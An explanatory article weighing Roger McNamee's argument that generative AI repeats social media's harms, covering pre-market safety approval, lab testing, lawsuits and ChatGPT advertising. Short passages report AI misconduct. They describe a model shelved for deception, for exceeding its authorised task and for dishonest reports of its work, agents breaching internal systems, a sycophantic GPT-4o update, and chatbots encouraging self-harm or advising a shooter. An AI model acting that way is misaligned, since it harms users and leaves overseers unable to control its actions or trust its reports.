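# Roger McNamee's argument that generative AI repeats social media's harms

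## Who Roger McNamee is and what he says social media did

Roger McNamee (born 1956) is an American technology investor who became one of the best-known critics of Facebook. Since 2023 he has made the same criticism of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. He argues that the companies selling it, like social media companies before them, release products to everyone before showing that they are safe and leave the public to bear the harm.

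Most of the products he has in mind run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. McNamee's criticism of social media also involves engagement, which is how much time and attention users give a product. Platforms funded by advertising try to maximise it. He also uses the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for a business that collects data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit.

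### Career and break with Facebook

McNamee joined the fund manager T. Rowe Price as an analyst in 1982, and by 1989 he was running its Science & Technology Fund. He later co-founded the investment firms Integral Capital Partners (1991), Silver Lake Partners (1999) and Elevation Partners (2004). In *Regulate Tech — Big Time*, the Old Goats newsletter's record of a group call in May 2023, he attributed his career to the luck of being in the room when the founders of Netscape, Amazon and Google presented their companies.

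McNamee met Mark Zuckerberg in 2006, advised him not to sell Facebook, and mentored him until 2009. In *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, he told the podcaster Gil Duran that the arrangement ended over Facebook's growth. When Facebook had a quarter of a billion users, McNamee says, he warned that growing further would mean doing business in places and on terms that Zuckerberg should avoid. Zuckerberg replied that he wanted two or three billion, and McNamee refused to be part of it. This is McNamee's recollection of a private conversation. Elevation Partners bought Facebook shares in 2009 and 2010, so the break was not financial.

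McNamee went public in 2017. That May he visited the Senate Intelligence Committee, which was looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election. He later told Anita Felicelli of the California magazine Alta that he wanted the senators to see that the problem was Facebook itself, a tool that anybody could use to interfere. He followed with a column in USA Today in August. His book *Zucked: Waking Up to the Facebook Catastrophe* came out in February 2019 and became a bestseller. It describes how he came to believe that Facebook's design had let bad actors tip the 2016 election, and that Zuckerberg and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg did not care. In May 2019 he urged a Canadian parliamentary committee to get governments to shut down Facebook and similar sites until they reformed.

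TIME's author page for Roger McNamee lists fourteen essays from June 2020 to December 2022, nearly all on Facebook, Twitter, Amazon or antitrust law. The first essay it lists on AI is from April 2023. McNamee saw Facebook from the inside only before 2010. His account of what the company did later relies, like those of other critics, on leaked documents and other people's testimony.

### What he says changed after 2009

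McNamee thinks Silicon Valley used to be different. In his telling, it grew out of the space programme and the hippie values of early Apple and Atari, and it made money by helping people get more done. Engineers had little computing power, memory or bandwidth to work with, so they had to listen to customers and build what they would pay for. These limits began to loosen around 2003, when start-ups could rent servers instead of building their own. He estimates that the cost of a first working product fell from about $150 million to $10 million.

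After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks cut interest rates to near zero. Investors earned almost nothing on bonds, so they took larger risks, and founders learned that they could raise more money by telling a more ambitious story. Facebook and Google, meanwhile, had data on almost everyone. They knew what their users did on their own services, and McNamee told Old Goats that they bought data on purchases, phone locations and prescriptions from brokers. They used all this data to model how the whole population behaves, then matched each user to the patterns. Behavioural economists had already shown that people make predictable mistakes, and a company with enough data could tell when a particular person was likely to make one.

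The last factor was weak regulation. Congress passed no new rules for the industry and, McNamee says, regulators did not enforce the old ones. He points to the Federal Trade Commission's decision in 2013 to drop a case against Google. He also thinks politicians had a reason not to intervene. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had used Facebook to reach its supporters' friends, and Donald Trump's campaign took the idea further in 2016, after which everyone in politics knew the platform might help or hurt them. With free money, free data and nobody policing the results, exploiting people's weaknesses became an easier business than making them productive.

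Facebook is his main example. He says that anger and fear hold attention, so the company showed its users content that provoked both. He also says that in 2016 the consultancy Cambridge Analytica matched 30 million voter files to Facebook accounts, about one voter in eight, and that the Trump campaign used the result to discourage likely opponents from voting. On Instagram, he first argues that photo filters made teenage girls jealous by making ordinary people look better than they do in life. As proof, he cites Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave the Wall Street Journal thousands of pages of internal research in 2021. In McNamee's summary, whenever critics attacked Facebook, the company studied the complaint and found that the truth was worse.

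McNamee extends the pattern to companies that have little to do with social media. He says Uber and Lyft took advantage of drivers, DoorDash of restaurants, and financial start-ups of gaps in banking rules. The list he gave Felicelli includes Spotify, the gig economy, crypto, self-driving cars, the metaverse and generative AI. In his account, these ventures all made a distant promise that needed enormous capital, and were willing to lose money until their competitors had gone and they could raise prices. He thinks generative AI fits because people readily attribute a mind to anything that talks like a person. He says its makers trained it to be plausible rather than accurate, using copyrighted work and personal information taken without permission.

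The weakest step in McNamee's argument is the one about interest rates. He says they stayed near zero until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the Federal Reserve began raising them in December 2015, had its main rate above 2 per cent by the end of 2018, and returned it to near zero only in the pandemic. The rate was already close to 4 per cent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2024 McNamee still hoped that higher interest rates would make generative AI the last of the series, and said that only Microsoft's support had kept it going. By June 2025 he was telling Duran that the industry would have spent $600 billion by the end of the year, and that the profits of existing monopolies were paying for it. That explanation may well be right, but it means cheap credit can't be what links Facebook to ChatGPT, so the comparison has to rest on data and weak enforcement.

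### How firm the record is

The evidence on anger is good where it concerns what platforms show people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system picked with those in a chronological feed. The ranking system favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, but users did not prefer the political posts it picked.

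It is much less certain whether this makes a country more divided. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran several large experiments. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content in some 23,000 people's Facebook feeds by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and found that polarisation barely changed (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024).

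Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in a more recent experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They changed the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw less partisan hostility warmed to the other party by roughly two points on a hundred-point scale. None of these experiments can show what fifteen years of such feeds did to a whole society, because the participants still lived among people whose feeds hadn't changed. The experiments do rule out the idea that changing one person's feed for a few weeks transforms that person's politics.

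McNamee says that the 2016 operation "worked magnificently", which goes further than anyone has been able to prove. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian propaganda on Twitter during that campaign. A small group of users, most of them already strongly Republican, saw the bulk of it, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. It did not cover Facebook or the Trump campaign's own advertising. Trump won the three deciding states by fewer than 80,000 votes in all, so even a tiny effect could have been enough to change the result.

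The fiercest argument is over teenagers. In *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that an epidemic of teenage mental illness began in many countries in about 2012, and that a major cause was social life moving onto smartphones. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), offers some of the best causal evidence for that view. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so the researchers could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. Mental health worsened at colleges after Facebook arrived. However, the students were older than the teenagers Haidt describes, and Facebook in 2005 was a much simpler product than it later became.

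Other researchers find effects too small to explain an epidemic. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. In their six-week experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06 of a standard deviation and leaving Instagram by 0.04, with the Instagram gain concentrated among women under 25. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the field in 2023 and did not conclude that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. The Instagram result for young women matters because an average can hide serious harm to a minority, but the evidence in these studies still falls far short of the harm McNamee describes.

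There is better evidence of what the companies knew. In Instagram's own research, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, the app made them feel worse. Meta replied that on most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. *What Careless People Teaches Us About the Tech Lobby's Playbook*, an article in After Babel, a newsletter that campaigns on the issue, relays a former employee's account of a document leaked in 2017. According to her, Facebook was offering advertisers access to 13-to-17-year-olds at moments when they felt "worthless". Facebook denied offering any such tool. McNamee goes further and says Instagram's makers designed it to make teenage girls jealous because jealousy sells advertising. It is hard to believe that this was the motive at the start, because the app launched with its filters in 2010 and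 carried no advertisements until 2013.

In November 2023, McNamee wrote in *Kids have been used like guinea pigs on Big Tech's platforms* that a wave of lawsuits might protect children where Congress and the White House had not. A few months later he was less hopeful. He expected federal judges to protect Meta by applying the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta won a large federal case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved it was a monopoly, but that case concerned competition, not safety.

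State juries went the other way in March 2026. One in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. One in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers got past Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps instead of the posts on them. Meta disputed both verdicts. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether two products were a substantial cause of one person's suffering, which population averages cannot settle.

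McNamee's comparison with AI is well supported when it rests on how social media companies behaved. They built their products for engagement, had evidence that some users were suffering, and carried on. The comparison has much less support when it rests on his claims about the scale of the harm, such as a stolen election or a generation made ill.

### Main pieces and appearances on AI

- 5 April 2023: *There Is Only One Question That Matters with AI*, his TIME essay on releasing products before proving them safe.
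- May 2023: the Old Goats conversation, on regulating the technology industry.
- Mid-2023: interview on CNBC.
- 17 July 2023: The Road to Now (2023), a history podcast, on why listeners should not believe the hype about AI.
- Early 2024: interview with Felicelli in Alta.
- December 2024: interview on the news programme Democracy Now!
- June 2025: The Nerd Reich's *Empire of AI* (2025), a podcast episode with the journalist Karen Hao.
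- July 2025: interview on CNBC.
- September 2025: Guardian essay warning of a reckoning for investors, which Futurism's *Tulip Mania* quotes.
- July 2026: remarks posted by IWB (2026), in *AI is not a small bubble. It's a humongous bubble*.
- 23 October 2026: *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, an essay in The Nerve.

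## Release before proof of safety

The central question of McNamee's April 2023 TIME essay is whether private companies should be free to run "uncontrolled experiments" on the whole population, meaning to release a product to everyone without safeguards or consent. He wants the law to require pre-market approval, so that a company could sell a product only after showing that it is safe, as with new drugs.

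McNamee says the industry has run such experiments for more than a decade. He accuses Instagram of setting out to make teenagers envious, and says the same of Snapchat and TikTok. He also says that older, narrower kinds of AI had already led to civil rights violations in mortgage lending, policing and the screening of job applicants. With LLMs, he argues, the industry is bringing the same habits to an experiment at least a hundred times larger. He does not expect the companies to show restraint, because nothing stops them from putting shareholders first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted to worrying about the technology but was still building bigger models as fast as he could.

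If companies release powerful products untested, and some of the harm is grave and hard to undo, there is a case for testing first even if social media did less damage than McNamee believes. But he does not specify how safe a product must be before release. Drug regulators judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, which is much harder to determine for a chatbot.

### The pause letter

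McNamee was responding to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. Nearly 3,000 people had signed it when McNamee wrote, and more than 27,000 had by early May.

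McNamee thought the letter focused on the wrong problem. He was drawn to the objection of AI scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender that its sponsors were so absorbed by the future that they overlooked the harm AI was already doing. He also thought a six-month pause would change nothing, because the companies would come back with the same incentives. In his experience, they treat self-regulation as permission to do as they please.

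McNamee was a little unfair here, because the letter did explain what the pause was for. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and governments would set up AI regulators and make companies liable for harm. But the labs would have helped write their own rules, which is what he distrusts. No leading lab paused, so nobody learned what a six-month pause could have achieved.

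More fundamentally, the letter would have restricted training AI, while McNamee wanted to restrict selling it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made clear that products already on the market could stay there, but McNamee cared most about the products people were already using.

### Two of his numbers

As an example of the industry's experiments, McNamee writes that in 2012 Facebook "made 155,000 people sad" without their knowledge. He is referring to a 2014 study by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the emotional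 words in users' own posts.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, which is where McNamee's number comes from. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and about four more negative words in every ten thousand. The first effect was 0.02 of a standard deviation and the second 0.001. Even with the larger effect, a random person from the altered group would be a less positive writer than a random person from its control group only about 50.6 per cent of the time. The researchers counted words and did not measure anybody's mood. In another group, where Facebook hid negative posts, people wrote slightly more positively.

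The study does not show that Facebook made 155,000 people sad. The researchers argued that tiny effects still matter at Facebook's size, since even the smallest would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about the total across a vast population, but McNamee's sentence makes a claim about each person.

McNamee's point about consent is well supported. The researchers treated Facebook's data policy, which every user accepts on joining, as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board did not review the project because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Inder Verma (2014), called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to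 follow them.

The example also fits his phrase badly because this experiment had control groups and public results. A normal product launch has neither, so nobody can say afterwards what effect it had. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, some people think companies mainly learned from the outcry to stop talking about such experiments.

McNamee also says that ChatGPT had "one billion total users" two months after its launch, but he seems to have confused users with visits. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated in *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* that the site had a billion visits from 153 million visitors in February 2023. McNamee's figure of 100 million active users matches an estimate by the bank UBS, which Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported, but UBS also used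 Similarweb's data. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) put more trust in a press report of just over 30 million users, which was based on people who knew OpenAI's figures.

McNamee's figure of a billion users was at least six times too high when he gave it. OpenAI later announced that it had passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). McNamee was right that the product would reach a large part of humanity before anyone knew its effects.

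### An FDA for technology

In May 2023 McNamee set out his remedy on the Old Goats call. He said regulating technology was simpler than regulating healthcare or banks, because it needed only three things: safety, privacy and competition. Technology companies would have to prove a product safe before selling it, like makers of drugs, aircraft and cars. They could use personal data only to deliver the service a person had asked for. Competition would let alternatives reach the market.

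McNamee wanted an agency "a level above the FDA", the US drug regulator, to enforce the safety rule. It would also have power over products already on sale, which is the most drastic part of the plan. He said that no consumer technology product then on the market would survive the agency's review without major changes. An agency that withdraws a new drug can send patients back to an older one, but by 2026 withdrawing ChatGPT would have affected a billion people, many of whom used it for work.

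Chatbots are hard to test as drugs are because they have no single use. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, so a trial can measure whether patients with that condition get better. People ask chatbots about homework, tax, code and grief, and no trial could cover it all. McNamee answered that regulators needn't understand the technology, only its consequences, and should ask whether a company took appropriate steps to eliminate bias and harm. That would be workable, but checking a company's conduct is a weaker requirement than proof that its product is safe.

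Requiring approval also tends to favour large firms, which can afford the tests. That same month, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI, and critics suspected that he wanted to keep smaller rivals out. McNamee's competition rule is meant to address this, but he did not explain how a start-up would pay for the proof his safety rule requires.

McNamee answered the claim that regulation would kill innovation by saying that engineering means finding the best solution within constraints. He said that if the government told companies they could not hurt people, they would quickly adapt and make good products. He responded similarly to the argument that America can't slow down because of China, saying that America wins with things like jet aircraft. That example supports his case more than he may have noticed, because a regulator must certify an airliner before it can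 carry passengers. But certification can fail. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Jonathan Alter, the journalist who publishes Old Goats, offered a further defence. He argued that a mistake in approving a drug can kill, while a mistake in a technology rule is easy to fix in the next version, so there is little risk in acting fast. McNamee said he agreed with how Alter framed the problem. But even if a technology rule may be easy to rewrite, getting a legislature to do it can be hard. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 and did not narrow it until 2018, despite years of complaints.

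Delaying a helpful product also does harm, because people go without its benefits. McNamee barely addressed this in 2023, because he thought AI's benefits fell far short of its promoters' promises. If he underestimated those benefits, his remedy would do more harm.

### What the labs test

The leading labs do test their models before release. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, OpenAI measures whether a model could give serious help to someone making biological or chemical weapons or mounting a cyberattack, and whether it could speed up AI research. If a model crosses a set threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The labs also pay outsiders to attack their models, and they have given British and American government institutes early access to some models.

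These policies mostly address catastrophes and were not designed to find out how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely teenager, which is closer to McNamee's concern. They are also promises that a company can rewrite. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as one of the main risks it tracked. A drug company may not skip a trial because a competitor did, but OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

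AI companies have rushed several launches. OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged, according to the press report that Willison summarised. *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) notes that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, was giving young teenagers dangerous advice within days of being added to the app in 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because users in a trial had liked the new version, even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The update turned out to flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This case most closely matches McNamee's account of social media, because OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' concerns.

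There is now evidence on the other side. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first time a leading lab has publicly slowed a model's development for that reason. OpenAI decided its 2023 framework was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and would not say when its largest training run would resume.

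The pause did not last long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month, a pace called "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it gave an honest account of what it had done. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2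 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in the newsletter post "AI #195".

Shelving a finished model weeks before launch is expensive, and OpenAI's decision to do so counts against the idea that these companies will release a model whether or not it is safe. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The agency McNamee proposes could have stopped OpenAI if it had decided to release the model anyway, but no such agency exists.

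The events of August also exposed a gap in McNamee's plan. Axios listed OpenAI's agents breaching internal systems among the behaviours found in recent testing. A model that can break into computers may do damage before anyone has bought it, so a rule that applies only at the point of sale would come too late. The pause letter's focus on training was better suited to this risk.

### The evidence on harm to users

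By October 2026, McNamee was citing specific harms in The Nerve: chatbots that had assisted suicides, ChatGPT's role in a school shooting in British Columbia, and studies that he said linked chatbots to cognitive impairment. He wrote that the first two suggest current products do not meet consumer safety standards.

McNamee's source on suicide is a TIME article about a Northeastern University study of how users get around chatbots' safeguards. The article also mentions reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm. The lawsuits are more informative. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Others have also sued, including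 the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims echo ones that Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent findings.

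Courts have established little so far. A federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in May 2025, but the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard it. In November 2026 the families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold it responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Any user base that large would include many suicidal people, so the estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made them suicidal, but at that scale a small flaw in how a chatbot responds could matter a great deal.

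The shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and the company did not tell the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which retells a Guardian report. OpenAI has said it banned her account but saw no sign of a credible, imminent plan.

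The rest is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, claiming that a single phone call could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province says Altman and other leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police. Its attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Survivors and others have brought 37 claims of their own (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). In November, Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quoted the chatbot telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

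That makes it hard to believe the product was ready for a troubled teenager. It is less clear whether a warning would have saved anyone, because police already knew of her mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home, then later returned them. The case also supports a different remedy from the one McNamee stresses. OpenAI's monitoring worked, but the company made the wrong decision about what to do next. Drug makers must tell the FDA about serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, and a similar duty to report danger would have been more useful here than a test before launch.

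McNamee's evidence on cognitive decline is much thinner. He links to an article about a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those using a search engine or nothing, and most could not quote from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which some ChatGPT users had to write unaided. The study shows that people engage less with an essay when AI helps them write it, but it did not test whether their minds decline. The researchers asked journalists not to describe the findings as brain damage.

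### What the law requires

No general law in America or Europe requires an AI company to prove a chatbot safe before releasing it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report on those assessments when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the Act defines a catastrophe as something that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so neither a teenager's suicide nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting would count as one. A separate California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

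The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Makers of systems for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit and policing, must complete a safety assessment before sale, though in most cases they may do it themselves. McNamee complained about these three uses in 2023.

OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It has also backed four more Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. A system that let outsiders both test a model and block its release would be much like McNamee's agency, but the existing laws rely mainly on companies to test their own models and report the results.

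Utah has tried something closer to his idea on a very small scale. In October 2026 it began letting an AI made by Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions". The AI may prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

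The scheme is practical because the AI does one job and a doctor can tell whether it was done properly, but 500 patients are too few to show much about rare harms. If none of them had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about six in a thousand, by the usual statistical rule. For a chatbot with a billion users, a harm that affected one in a million would affect a thousand people, and a trial would need about three million participants to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it once. No company could run that trial before launch, so under a workable version of McNamee's rule, companies would have to release products in stages and keep monitoring them after they go on sale.

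## Personal data, advertising and political power

In a CNBC interview in mid-2023, McNamee said of generative AI that there was "no way to monetize this other than surveillance capitalism". He reasons that every chatbot answer uses expensive computing and that most people won't pay for something they can get free. The companies would therefore have to learn about their users and sell advertisers the chance to reach them, as Facebook did. A chatbot funded that way profits, as Facebook does, from keeping people on it longer.

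Sam Altman gave the US Senate a different account on 16 May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether people should worry about companies using AI to manipulate them for money. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said yes, but that OpenAI was not building profiles of its users because "we wouldn't have an ad-based business model". He told Senator Jon Ossoff that OpenAI tried not to design for engagement, and that it was so short of the chips that run its models that "the less people use our products, the better". When Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." He preferred subscriptions, but thought advertising might be the only way to serve some people.

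Altman was describing OpenAI's business in 2023 and made no promise about its future. His reason for not wanting people to use its products more was also temporary, since it depended on a shortage of chips.

### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort". On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI chose them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user had responded to, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

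A language model reads the conversation and proposes suitable advertisements, separately from the system that writes the reply (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026)). The advertisers then compete in an auction based on relevance as well as price. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for sales instead of clicks.

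OpenAI has put limits on advertising in ChatGPT. It labels the advertisements, places them below the answer and says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers see totals but not users' conversations. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18, and at launch it kept them out of conversations about health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free tier can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. However, the settings OpenAI pictured at launch included a page for the user's "Interests", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that the company was not trying to build profiles.

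Advertising still brings in a small share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a shopping day that may have inflated the later figure (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating", so advertising supplied roughly 4 to 6 per cent of it.

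The rest comes mainly from subscriptions and businesses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid, yet consumers supplied about 70 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. McNamee was right that few people would pay, but one subscriber at $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Even at the Cyber Monday pace, advertising brings in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

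Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. That month it promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and it mocked OpenAI's advertising plans in a Super Bowl commercial, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that a chatbot without ads has no incentive except to give a helpful answer. But a company that charges by use or sells more expensive plans still gains when customers use its product more, and Anthropic could change its mind, as OpenAI did.

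### Meta and the older advertising companies

Meta fits McNamee's prediction better, because it already had an advertising business. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. More than a billion people used Meta AI each month. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users could adjust their advertising preferences but not opt out of this use of their conversations. Meta said it would exclude some sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics.

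Meta's new privacy policy covers what people ask its AI, what they ask it to do and what it replies. It also covers what users tell the AI about other people, as Naidu (2025) noted in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Someone who has never opened the chatbot can therefore appear in its records because a friend asked it for advice. Meta initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the change. All three have stronger privacy laws than the United States, which suggests that such laws can at least delay changes like this one.

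Microsoft was testing advertisements in its Bing chatbot by March 2023, so McNamee's prediction was already coming true there when he made it. Google now puts advertisements in AI-written search results.

McNamee's claim that there was no other way to make money was wrong. Subscriptions and business customers were bringing the industry tens of billions of dollars a year before ChatGPT carried any advertising. But most ChatGPT users don't pay the full price, and they now use a product that analyzes their conversations to sell to them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the expansion as an attempt to help cover OpenAI's AI costs, which is the pressure McNamee identified. The order of events also matches an account he gave Duran, borrowed from the novelist Cory Doctorow, in which a company gets people hooked on a good product, then brings in advertising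 and gradually makes the product worse. ChatGPT has reached the advertising stage, though it's too early to say whether the product will decline.

It is also too early to know whether advertising will make chatbots hold people's attention as social media does. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. However, extra conversations, which once only cost the company money, can now earn advertising revenue. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o ten months before the first advertisement, so a company can give too much weight to users' approval even when its revenue comes from subscriptions.

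### Whether the training data was stolen

McNamee says AI companies stole the copyrighted work and personal information they used as training data. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on authors' books was fair use, the American exception that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. He also ruled that keeping a permanent library of more than seven million pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. It is reasonable to call the pirated copies stolen, but the judge did not describe the training that way.

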